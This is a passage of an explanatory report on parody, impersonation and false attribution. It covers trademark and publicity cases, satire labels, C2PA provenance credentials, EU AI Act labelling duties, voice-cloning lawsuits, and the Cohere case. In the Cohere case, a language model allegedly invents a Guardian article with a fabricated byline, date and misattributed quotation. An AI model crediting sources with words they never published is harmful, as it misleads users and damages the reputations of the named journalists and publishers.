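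The same distinction applies to Kestrel News, the broadcaster from the bank example. A filmmaker who showed frightened customers watching a Kestrel News bulletin could still invoke the Rogers test where lower courts accept it, but the publisher of a satirical website called Kestrel News could not, because the name would be used to identify who runs the site.

The toy's maker could still win without the Rogers test. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that a parody must evoke enough of the original for people to recognise it, but must also create contrasts that make the joke clear. A court can consider those contrasts when it assesses confusion. The toy also carried a printed disclaimer of any affiliation with the distillery, but according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice Kagan considered the toy's similarities to the bottle more prominent, much as Lightman had thought the heading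 outweighed the standfirst.

The rest of the dispute shows how uncertain judgments of parody can be. Jack Daniel's had a survey in which 29% of potential buyers were likely to be confused, about twice the level that persuaded courts in the older restaurant and petrol cases. According to JD Supra (2025), the trial judge first gave this survey "prevailing weight" and found infringement, but gave it "little weight" and found none when the case came back in January 2025. Justice Sotomayor had already warned in a separate opinion that some respondents mistakenly believed every parody needs the brand owner's permission. LexBlog quotes her concern that relying on such answers would give rich brands an "effective veto over mockery".

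This time the judge held that the toy was a successful parody, because its references to dog mess made clear that it was not a Jack Daniel's product (Venable, *Out of the Doghouse*, 2025). He still found that the toy harmed the brand's reputation, a separate claim called dilution by tarnishment that doesn't require confusion. An appeals court disagreed on 4 August 2026, lifting the ban on the toy and telling the lower court to enter judgment for VIP on the tarnishment claim (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the appeals judges also criticised an expert for ignoring the effect of the joke.

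Bradshaw's column and VIP's toy both had a disclaimer in small type. VIP had also changed the name itself, so anyone who read it saw the joke at once, whereas the Standard printed Clark's name unaltered. A diary column was also a more plausible product for a politician who writes diaries than a dog toy was for a whiskey company. A spoof bulletin is closer to the diary column, since broadcasters make news. Renaming the channel "Kestrel Snooze" would therefore do more to prevent confusion than small print beneath the real name.

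### Parody that first passes for the real thing

A label in the heading may protect readers but ruin a joke. The satirical newspaper The Onion argued this to the US Supreme Court in October 2022, in a brief supporting Anthony Novak.

*Anthony Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio* (Thapar, 2022) describes a Facebook page Novak created that copied the name and profile picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio. He published about half a dozen posts in less than a day, including one advertising free abortions in a police van. Nearly a dozen people called the police station. A few asked whether the page was real, and the others were confused or wanted to report it. When the department posted a warning on its official page, Novak copied it word for word onto his own. He also deleted comments saying his page was fake. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice say he did not want anyone to spoil the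 joke.

Police arrested Novak under a law against using a computer to disrupt police operations, and he spent four days in jail before making bail. After a jury acquitted him, he sued. The appeals court ruled that the officers were immune because they could reasonably have believed they had grounds to arrest him. It said that whether the US Constitution protected deleting the comments and copying the warning was a difficult question, since the Constitution does not protect impersonating the police. Thapar added that a scammer could not escape the law by putting jokes in a misleading copy of a government website.

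In a brief to the Supreme Court, The Onion argued that parody works by tricking people into thinking it is real. Readers take the opening at face value, notice that something is wrong, and then realise that they have been following the logic of something that deserves ridicule. A disclaimer at the top removes the first step. The Onion demonstrated the method by claiming a daily readership of 4.3 trillion in the solemn form of a legal filing. It also argued that courts should judge parody by its effect on a reasonable reader, who needs no disclaimer. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it never ruled on the argument.

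The Onion's argument can be reconciled with the Clark ruling. Lightman objected to deception that was more than momentary, and the kind of joke The Onion describes only has to fool readers for a moment. The harder cases are imitations that contain no joke and parodies that some people don't read far enough to recognize.

In *Oddur Fridriksson v Samherji HF*, Mann (2025) considered a hoax by an Icelandic artist known as ODEE, who registered samherji.co.uk and built a website that appeared to belong to Samherji, a fishing company accused of bribing Namibian officials. The site announced "WE'RE SORRY" above a link to a press release promising restitution. Nothing on the site indicated that Samherji had not written it. A trade publication, The Fishing Daily, reported the apology as genuine. Another journalist recognised that the site was fake and wrote to the press contact, who declined to comment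 further. ODEE revealed the hoax six days after Samherji discovered the site, in a press release issued only in Iceland.

ODEE told the court that the work needed some deception to be effective, and The Onion had argued something similar. He lost on passing off, copyright and malicious falsehood, and in July 2025 Mann refused him permission to appeal. For the copyright claim, the court used a European definition under which a parody evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and expresses humour or mockery. Mann found neither a noticeable difference nor any humour. ODEE had also painted "We're Sorry" on the side of a museum in Reykjavik, but the lower court saw no such problem with that because the wall was not presented as a statement by the company.

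Readers seem to be worst at spotting satire that flatters their side. For *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real* (2019), the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen repeatedly surveyed Americans over six months about false political claims that had spread widely online. For eight of the 23 claims from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed the claim. Democrats were more often fooled by The Onion, though to a lesser degree. The surveys measured belief in the claims, and some believers may have met a claim second-hand without seeing the site. Even so, the results weaken The Onion's assumption that readers will recognize parody.

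Whether viewers can tell that the bank report is a parody depends a lot on the story. If Kestrel News appears to announce that the bank has halted withdrawals "so that the money can get some rest", most viewers will realize within a sentence that it is a joke. A bulletin that says only that withdrawals have stopped gives them no way to tell, even if its author calls it satire afterwards.

### What labels do to belief

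A label can only work if people notice it. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) studied labels on advertisements written to look like news articles, which pose much the same problem as the standfirst. Fewer than one in ten participants recognised the article as advertising. Labels in the middle or at the bottom worked better than labels at the top, and plain words such as "advertising" helped. An eye-tracking experiment indicated that position mattered because it affected whether people looked at the label. People may therefore not read a label at the top of the page, which is where the Standard put its explanation.

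When people do see a label, its wording matters. *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) compared three kinds of warning on inaccurate Facebook posts. A notice that the publisher described itself as a humour site worked better than a warning from fact-checkers or other users. Perhaps readers find it easier to accept that they missed a joke than that they believed a lie. A satire label takes away some of the satire's surprise, but this result suggests that it protects readers.

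In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024, *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered belief in it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants apparently assumed that a model had written the entire headline without human supervision.

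An AI label therefore makes people slightly more doubtful of true and false reports alike. It also describes only how a report was made, whereas impersonation misleads people about who made it. Broadcasters use AI too, so a viewer who sees "AI-generated" beside the Kestrel News logo could reasonably conclude that Kestrel News had generated the bulletin. A label saying "Not made by Kestrel News" would correct that mistake.

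Labels on some items also change how people judge the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this by showing headlines to 5,271 people. Compared with people who saw no warnings, those who saw warnings on some of the false headlines believed those headlines modestly less, but believed the false headlines without warnings more.

Bayes' rule explains why even a sensible reader would react this way. If labels appear on a share *L* of forgeries and never on genuine reports, then

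odds of "genuine" when there is no label = odds before ÷ (1 − *L*).

Suppose that genuine and forged reports are equally common and half of the forgeries have labels. An unlabelled report is then twice as likely to be genuine as forged. That is correct on average, but a forger can choose to leave the label off and so benefit from other people's honesty. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, some true headlines also had "verified" tags. The effect disappeared and even slightly reversed, presumably because readers could no longer take a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the story.

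### What is left after a screenshot

Satire often loses its label when it leaves the place where it was published. Marks & Clerk's *The parody exception to copyright infringement* describes a 2020 website that let visitors write parody headlines in the Guardian's house style and attach the name and photograph of a real contributor. Someone used it to make a headline with racist undertones under the name of the Labour politician David Lammy. The headline spread widely on social media, and some people apparently took it as genuine before Reuters fact-checkers identified it as fake. The Guardian's publisher had the site taken down by asserting copyright in the photographs.

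Visitors to the website knew what it was for because they had chosen the words themselves, but people who saw the image elsewhere had only the headline, the layout and Lammy's face. Image generators create the same problem, since the user knows that the bulletin is fake but later viewers may not. The intellectual property law firm Marks & Clerk suggests that the site could have used caricatures of the contributors instead. A caricature would have stayed with the headline when people shared the image.

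The table estimates what would happen to different signs of parody or forgery in a shared image of the bank report.

| Sign | After someone crops the edges | After a screenshot | After someone retells the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of text below the image | Lost | Kept if it is in the frame | Lost |
| Visible watermark in a corner | Lost | Kept if it is in the frame | Lost |
| Altered name in the logo | Kept unless the logo goes too | Kept | Usually lost |
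| Credential stored with the file | Usually lost or no longer valid | Lost | Lost |
| Invisible watermark in the pixels | Often kept | Often kept | Lost |
| Obviously absurd story | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept |

Only an absurd story is likely to survive all three. An altered name is the next most likely to survive, and people can see it without special software. It also helps that cropping out the logo removes the false sign of origin. A disclaimer in the corner is least useful to people who receive a copy from someone else, and they need it most.

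### How a provenance credential works

A provenance credential instead records who issued a file. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The standard relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked keys. The owner signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

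If Kestrel News wanted to sign a genuine report, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. A certificate authority checks the broadcaster's identity and issues a certificate that links its name to its public key.
2. Software calculates a hash of the video, which is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
3. The software writes a manifest, a record containing the hash and statements about how the broadcaster made and edited the video.
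4. It signs the manifest with the private key, then attaches the manifest, signature and certificate to the file.

To check the file, a viewer's software first recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, which reveals any change to the video. It then uses the public key to check the signature, which reveals any change to the manifest. Finally, it checks that the certificate was valid when the broadcaster signed and that its issuer is on a list of trusted authorities.

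If all three checks succeed, the viewer knows that someone with the broadcaster's private key signed this exact file. The report could still be wrong, because the signature is evidence of who issued it, not of whether the bank has halted withdrawals. Someone who stole the key could sign a forgery. A forger could also obtain a valid certificate for a company called "Kestrel Media Group" and rely on viewers not noticing the difference. Trademark courts deal with the same problem of similar names.

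A missing credential proves much less than a valid one. The broadcaster may not sign its videos, a platform may have stripped the data during upload, or a viewer may have passed on a screenshot. Let *q* be the share of genuine copies that still have a working credential when they reach a viewer, and assume that forgeries never have one. Then

odds of "genuine" when there is no credential = odds before × (1 − *q*).

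Suppose the broadcaster signs every report but only 30% of copies keep the credential. If a viewer thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or forged and then finds no credential, the probability that it is real should fall only to about 41% (odds of 0.7 to 1). If 95% of copies kept the credential, it would fall to about 5% (odds of 1 to 20). Credentials therefore help honest sources prove their reports are genuine long before a missing credential helps viewers identify forgeries.

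### Authenticating real sources instead of restricting copies

If signatures worked everywhere, there would be less need to stop models from drawing logos. Authentication has an advantage over refusal because a forger can't produce the broadcaster's signature, whether they use a commercial model, an open-weight one or manual editing. Nor does anyone have to guess the purpose of a request, so film studios and fraud trainers would lose nothing. Satirists would benefit too, because they could publish a deadpan spoof without a disclaimer, and viewers who were unsure about it could check for the signature.

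The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues offers some support, because marking true headlines as verified removed the misplaced trust in unmarked ones. But participants saw those tags without having to do anything. Fewer people would see a credential they had to click to inspect, and nobody in a group chat would see one that was lost when the content was shared there.

If platforms preserved credentials and displayed them prominently, authentication would probably do more than refusal against organised campaigns, which have plenty of other tools. Until platforms do this, authentication offers little protection against a cloned correspondent's voice in a forwarded video, whereas refusal by the major services would at least stop some unskilled forgers. If viewers learned to distrust everything unsigned, they would also distrust authentic footage from small outlets and people filming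 on their phones who lack certificates.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes labelling a legal duty. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that software can detect them. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, must tell the audience about deepfakes and some AI-written text. Lumenova AI (2026), a compliance software company, points out that deployers still have this duty when they buy a model from another company.

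The act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Version 5 of the bank report, with the correspondent's cloned face and voice, clearly meets this definition. A realistic picture in version 4 probably does too, since a broadcaster is an existing entity. The duty for text covers material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

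If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but only that it exists, and in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. A note in the closing credits might be enough for a comedy programme. The word "evidently" is a problem for satire like The Onion's, which tries not to be evident at first. A clip that fools viewers for its first minute might qualify when they watch it to the end, but not when someone shares only the beginning.

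These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the AI system's risk category, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but left most of Article 50 on schedule. It gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The duty to disclose deepfakes has no grace period, Net Influencer reports. The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July and has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice for companies.

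Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Content published before the duties took effect needs no label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers. A teenager who shares a forged bulletin in a group chat may therefore have no duty to label it, but the company behind the model still has to mark the file.

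Article 50 applies to AI-made content in the same way whether or not it carries somebody else's name. A deployer could comply by adding a clear AI label to a bulletin that still appears to come from Kestrel News. The article does not cover a forger who edits a real broadcast by hand, although passing off, trademark or fraud law may apply to both the deployer and the forger.

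## What changes when the trusted source is a person?

A Kestrel News correspondent can't replace a cloned face or voice the way the company can redesign a forged logo. The correspondent also earns a living by being recognisable, and might object to an imitation that fools nobody or agree to one for a fee. The law on imitating people therefore depends more on consent and less on confusion than trademark law does.

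Imitating a person can mean writing in their manner, putting their name on the result, cloning their voice or face, or claiming a credential such as a medical licence. In the US, people's main legal protection is the right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law, so it varies by state.

| Act | Example | Who can usually object under US law |
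|---|---|---|
| Writing in a person's manner | A report in the correspondent's prose style, without a byline | Nobody, unless it copies actual text |
| Using the person's name | The correspondent's byline on a report they did not write | The person, if the use is commercial |
| Cloning a voice or face | A video in which the correspondent appears to read the report | The person, if the use is commercial |
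| Claiming a credential | A chatbot that calls itself a licensed doctor | Regulators and licensing boards |

### Writing in an author's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers who had master's degrees in creative writing. Both imitated well-known authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in original passages of up to 450 words. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage, without labels, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 other college-educated people.

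The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions and some examples of each author's work. The trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations to the AI ones. The other readers thought that the two were about equally close to the author's style and that the AI passages were better written.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors, which means that they trained it further on those books. The trained readers now chose the model's passage as the closer match about 74% of the time, and the other readers did so about 80% of the time. The paper reports the trained readers' preference as an odds ratio of 8.16. That sounds more dramatic because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one:

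(0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 8.1.

By the same arithmetic, the trained readers' odds ratio of 0.16 in the first test means they chose the AI passage about 29% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for the same length. This excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable book. Fine-tuning also made the imitations much harder to detect. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the passages from prompting alone but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

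The experiment shows that a model can compete with people whom a publisher might pay to write in an author's style. It didn't test whether readers would mistake the model's work for Atwood's, because it compared imitations only with other imitations. All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may need less help.

Ordinary people are harder to imitate in one respect, because models have seen far less of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2025), Wang and colleagues gave models a few writing samples from each of more than 400 everyday authors, along with a summary of what the new text should cover. The models partly matched the authors' styles in news and email but struggled with informal writing in blogs and forums. Email probably matters most for fraud. An employee who gets a payment request from the boss's address may check only whether it sounds roughly right.

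### Whether listeners notice a cloned voice

Commercial tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio, and the result often fools people, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). A voicemail greeting could be enough, so people who don't speak for a living are also at risk.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington and colleagues cloned voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Listeners thought that a clone and its real counterpart were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they recognised the AI voices only about 60% of the time, while guessing would have got about half right.

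The first result matters more for impersonation, because a viewer of the bank report may never wonder whether the voice is synthetic but will probably notice if the correspondent sounds like somebody else. Viewers compare the voice with a memory instead of a recording, so they should be less strict than the listeners in the experiment. But a regular viewer knows the correspondent far better than those listeners knew the speakers.

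### A singer, two voice actors and a radio host

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her hits in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency licensed the song, hired one of her former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial never mentioned Midler, but in 1988 a federal appeals court held in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* that she could sue.

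Copyright law did not protect her, because the agency had a licence for the song and the law allows people to imitate a recording. A California statute on the use of a person's voice did not protect her either, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. The court instead used common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions, to protect a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice against deliberate imitation to sell a product.

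Those conditions exclude many cases. A forger who clones the Kestrel correspondent's voice to start a bank run isn't selling anything, and a bank manager whose voice is cloned isn't widely known. Fraud law may cover both cases, but the Midler ruling doesn't fit either very well.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested the legal protection of professionals whose voices are valuable but not famous. People who turned out to be employees of Lovo, an AI voice-over company, hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The actors accuse Lovo of using their recordings to make and sell clones of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that a judge let their claims for breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity proceed. The judge dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims.

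That outcome makes sense because few people who hear an advertisement know which actor is speaking. A clone can take work from Lehrman even if nobody recognises his voice, so a rule against confusion would give him little protection, and a right to control the use of his voice gives him more. The ruling decided only which claims could continue, not whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged.

David Greene, who hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, which turns users' documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges that the default male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Greene accepts that Google never said the host was him. According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, Google says it based the voice on a paid professional actor.

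Some listeners did hear a resemblance. Journalists and users contacted Greene about it, and a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, wrote that the voice "sounded eerily like" him. But another review quoted in the complaint, from a travel technology site, compared the hosts only to "your typical NPR explainer". That reviewer may have recognised a genre's style, which nobody owns.

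Greene also hired a forensic company, which gave a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the voice on his recordings. The rating is a score on the company's own scale of −100% to 100%, where anything above 50% is "relatively high", and not a probability. The company found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters, which counts against the idea that the voice merely sounds like public radio. But it tested Greene because people had already noticed the likeness, and almost any synthetic voice will probably sound like at least one of thousands of male broadcasters.

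A confusion survey of NPR listeners would be better evidence, as long as the control group heard a different male voice read the same script in the same conversational manner. Even a clear result would not show whether Google meant to imitate him. In Midler's case, the agency's instructions to the backing singer showed that the imitation was deliberate.

Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about copied recordings, which would make the case a copyright dispute. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) and sent the case back to state court in July. He reasoned that the claims concerned what NotebookLM produced, not what Google had fed into it. Google also argued that the Midler case was different because a human had imitated the voice,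 but Breyer found that the Midler ruling covered voice imitation in general. He did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene.

Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that the California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October, rejecting its argument that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The suit can continue, but Greene still has to prove his allegations. If Google did use an actor, Greene's claim under the California statute may have the same problem as Midler's, and his common-law claim would depend on showing that Google chose or shaped the voice to resemble him.

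Other performers have brought similar cases. Google and Meta were asking federal judges in August to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued the music generator Suno over their "identifying attributes".

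### Real names on advice nobody gave

Grammarly's Expert Review used writers' names without copying a voice or a face. *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the journalist Julia Angwin's complaint against the tool's owner, describes what paying users saw. The tool displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Her name appeared beside passages of the user's text with comments such as "Sharpen the opening". The user learned that a suggestion was "inspired" by her only after clicking on the comment.

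The company also had a disclaimer, but as with the spoof diaries of Alan Clark, the name was more prominent than the explanation. Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years Long Loathing Of Grammarly* quotes the disclaimer as stating that references to experts did not indicate "any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement".

Angwin can make her case without showing that the disclaimer failed. Under California common law, according to her complaint, she has to prove that the company used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. New York law requires written consent before a business uses a living person's name for advertising or trade. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) explains that a right of publicity claim depends on whether a company used someone's identity, while a copyright claim depends on whether it copied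 their work.

How much harm the tool did still depends partly on whether users believed that Angwin had taken part. A user who got a bad grade after following "her" advice might blame her. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her describing a suggestion to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which she said could end a journalist's career. A poor imitation can therefore damage a writer's reputation. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that a good imitation could reduce a writer's income.

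The company's defence has some merit, because writers have always learned from the published work of people they admire. A tool could accurately summarise what Angwin has written about editing and name her as the source. Expert Review instead generated new advice based on a guess that she would agree with it. John Kaag, a philosophy professor quoted by Times Higher Education, said the company had used scholars' names as a design choice to make the feedback feel more credible.

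Newton asks in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* how different this is from what other AI companies do. Anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a draft as a famous journalist would, and the chatbot has probably learned from that journalist's articles. One difference is that the chatbot's user asked for an imitation and knows it is one. Another is that Superhuman chose the names itself and sold subscriptions with them. Neither difference matters much to a writer who mainly worries about losing editing work, because the chatbot can take that work too.

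Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out, then withdrew the tool. Its chief executive apologised but told Times Higher Education that very few people had used it and that the legal claims had no merit. The case is before Judge John Koeltl in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December 2026.

### New rights over a person's likeness

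The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would replace some of this variation between states with a national rule. The version introduced in April 2025 would give everyone, famous or not, a right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It would also make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas, and require platforms to remove replicas after a complaint. It has exceptions for uses such as news, commentary and parody.

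The bill would do little about Expert Review, which showed no faces and cloned no voices. The Authors Guild supports the bill but has urged Congress to add explicit protection for authors' names. That protection would need careful limits, since people have to use an author's name to review or quote a book. A ban on selling AI-generated advice under an author's name would still allow both.

In 2025 the Danish government proposed a similar right as part of copyright law, and planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. It concerns sharing, so a man who cloned the Kestrel correspondent's voice and kept the recording to himself would not infringe it.

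### Living artists and studio styles

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, users filled social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI said that it refused to imitate the style of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". But a studio's style can be largely that of one living artist. Ghibli's owes a great deal to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was 84 at the time.

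Exempting dead artists would make little sense if the rule were meant to prevent confusion. A forger makes more money from a "rediscovered" canvas by a dead master than from a birthday card in the style of a working illustrator, and only the canvas is likely to deceive its buyer. The table applies both possible purposes to four requests.

| Request | Could it mislead someone? | Could it replace a living artist's paid work? | Under OpenAI's 2025 rule |
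|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday card in a living illustrator's style | Unlikely | Yes, if the user would have commissioned one | Refuse |
| A print in that style with the illustrator's forged signature | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| A "lost" painting by a dead artist | Yes | Not that artist's | Allow, unless another rule applies |
| A family photograph in a studio's style | Unlikely | Possibly an animator's | Allow |

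The rule fits the aim of protecting livelihoods better, though not perfectly, because studios employ living artists who also need commissions. It is easier to apply than a rule about markets, since a model can usually tell whether a request names a living individual. It may also reflect a view that a personal style deserves more respect than a corporate one, even when money isn't at stake.

Refusing to imitate named artists and writers would have an uncertain effect on their livelihoods. A user can leave out the illustrator's name and ask for thick outlines, flat colours and tired-looking animals. A refusal based on names would also have missed the most successful imitations in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, because the models learned the authors' styles from the books used for fine-tuning. To protect novelists, a developer would have to check what customers upload for fine-tuning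 as well as their prompts.

Refusing to imitate a living illustrator's style also hurts users, including art students, who learn by copying. It gives the illustrator a kind of control over style that copyright law deliberately withholds, even though most of what makes a style recognisable was available to earlier artists too. Under a narrower rule, a model would refuse to forge the illustrator's signature but could still imitate the style for a birthday card. The illustrator would then have to compete with a model that produces similar work almost for free.

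### Claiming to be a doctor

A source can claim a false credential without imitating a real person. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Ellis, a licensed psychiatrist" may not resemble any real psychiatrist, just as the Denver Guardian was not a real newspaper. Patients who believe the chatbot are wrong about its qualifications, which can be more dangerous than mistaking one doctor for another.

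Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited developers and deployers of AI systems from implying that a licensed human provides the system's care or advice. The law covers titles, letters after a name and other wording, both in advertising and in the system's output. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it. A chatbot may still explain a drug's side effects, as long as nothing suggests that a licensed doctor is giving the explanation.

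This rule is easier to follow than most rules about imitation, because a developer knows its model has no medical licence. The model doesn't have to predict an audience's reaction or check whether anyone gave permission. The rule is harder to apply to fiction. A screenwriter who asks for a scene with a psychiatrist knows the character is invented, but someone in distress may talk to a "therapist" character for weeks and begin to rely on its supposed training.

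A real name makes a false credential more convincing. Patients can look up doctors in a public register, so a chatbot posing as an invented doctor would fail a simple check. A chatbot that used a practising psychiatrist's name and licence number would pass, and the psychiatrist might face complaints about the chatbot.

### When the person agrees

Politicians deliver speeches that others wrote, and many celebrities' memoirs have ghostwriters. This isn't impersonation, because the named person has approved the words. A model that refused to draft a chief executive's letter to staff would be refusing an ordinary office task. But approval doesn't prevent every kind of deception. Staff might feel cheated by a ghostwritten condolence note, even if they would hardly mind a ghostwritten letter about parking.

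Some people also license others to imitate them. Greene's complaint cites Speechify, a text-to-speech app that signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and MrBeast before cloning their voices. After Grammarly used one writer's name without permission, another AI company offered the writer $2,000 to do much the same, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*. Such offers help Greene and Angwin argue that they have lost something with a market price.

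A person can license their voice without approving everything it is used to say. If Snoop Dogg has agreed to have users' documents read aloud in his voice, that doesn't mean he has agreed to have it used to announce that a bank has halted withdrawals. Kaag's own chatbot, made for the company Rebind, avoids most of this problem. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden*, and the chatbot draws on his commentary word for word. The conversation is narrower, but users hear things Kaag actually said.

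Most requests for permitted imitation probably come from people who want a model to sound like them. One person may want help writing emails in their own style, while another may be losing their voice to illness and want to keep a copy of it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models serve these users least well in informal writing, where personality shows most.

Checking that users are who they claim to be is difficult. A voice service can ask a user to read a random sentence aloud and compare the reading with the recordings they want cloned. This stops someone who has only an old interview with the Kestrel correspondent, though a fraudster might use another cloning tool to generate the sentence in the correspondent's voice. A writing assistant connected to a user's email account has good evidence of whose style it is copying, because it has access to the messages they have sent.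 A chatbot given three pasted emails and the words "write like me" has no evidence that the user, rather than their boss, wrote them.

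## What if the model credits a source with words it never published?

Suppose a worried customer asks a chatbot for the Kestrel News article about their bank halting withdrawals. Kestrel News has published no such article, but the chatbot writes one, with a headline, a date and a correspondent's byline. The result is close to version 4 of the bank report, though nobody meant to forge it. False attribution means crediting a source with words or works it did not produce, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

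A model that credits a source with words it never published misleads the user, whereas a forgery misleads an audience and the user knows it is fake. Because the user's request was honest, a model that looked for signs of bad intent would find no reason to refuse.

### The Guardian article that never existed

In February 2025 fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Forbes, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in New York. Much of the case is about copyright, but their *Complaint* (2025) also accuses Cohere of putting their names on articles they never published. Cohere's Command language models have a feature called retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents, such as web pages, for the model to use in its answer. When users switch it off, the model has only what it learned in training. The publishers allege that if someone then asks for a particular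 article, Command often makes up the whole text without telling the user.

In one test, the publishers asked Command for a Guardian article of 7 October 2024 by its headline. The real article was about survivors of the massacre at the Nova music festival returning to the site a year later. Command produced an article about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, credited to Luke Harding of the Guardian and dated 29 June 2022. It attributed the quotation in the real headline, "The pain will never leave", to Tom Bagley, who according to the complaint was one of the people killed in the Nova Scotia shooting. The answer ended with an offer to continue the article.

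An alert reader might have noticed that an article marking one year since a 2020 shooting would not have come out in June 2022. Otherwise, the text had what people expect of a newspaper report, including a scene-setting opening, precise times and a prime minister in attendance. The user had supplied only the newspaper's name and the headline. The model added the byline and the date, much as Google's image generator put a real news anchor into a fake broadcast without being asked.

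### Cohere's defence

Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and some of the copyright claims, but McMahon refused on 13 November 2025. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. The ruling lets the case continue, but it doesn't establish that Cohere broke the law or that Command invents articles as often as the publishers say.

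Cohere argued first that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because its customers pay for access to the model, not for particular answers, and each answer is written once for a single user. McMahon disagreed because the names also appeared to people using Cohere's free online trial, which exists to attract paying customers. She added that an invented article could draw readers away from the publishers' own sites, where they might have subscribed or seen advertisements. Cohere objected that the publishers' examples came from their own investigators and did not show any of this happening to a real user. McMahon held that the investigators' evidence was enough for now.

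Oddly, this means a company that sells access to a model may be liable for an accidental false attribution, while a teenager who forges a broadcast out of spite may not be.

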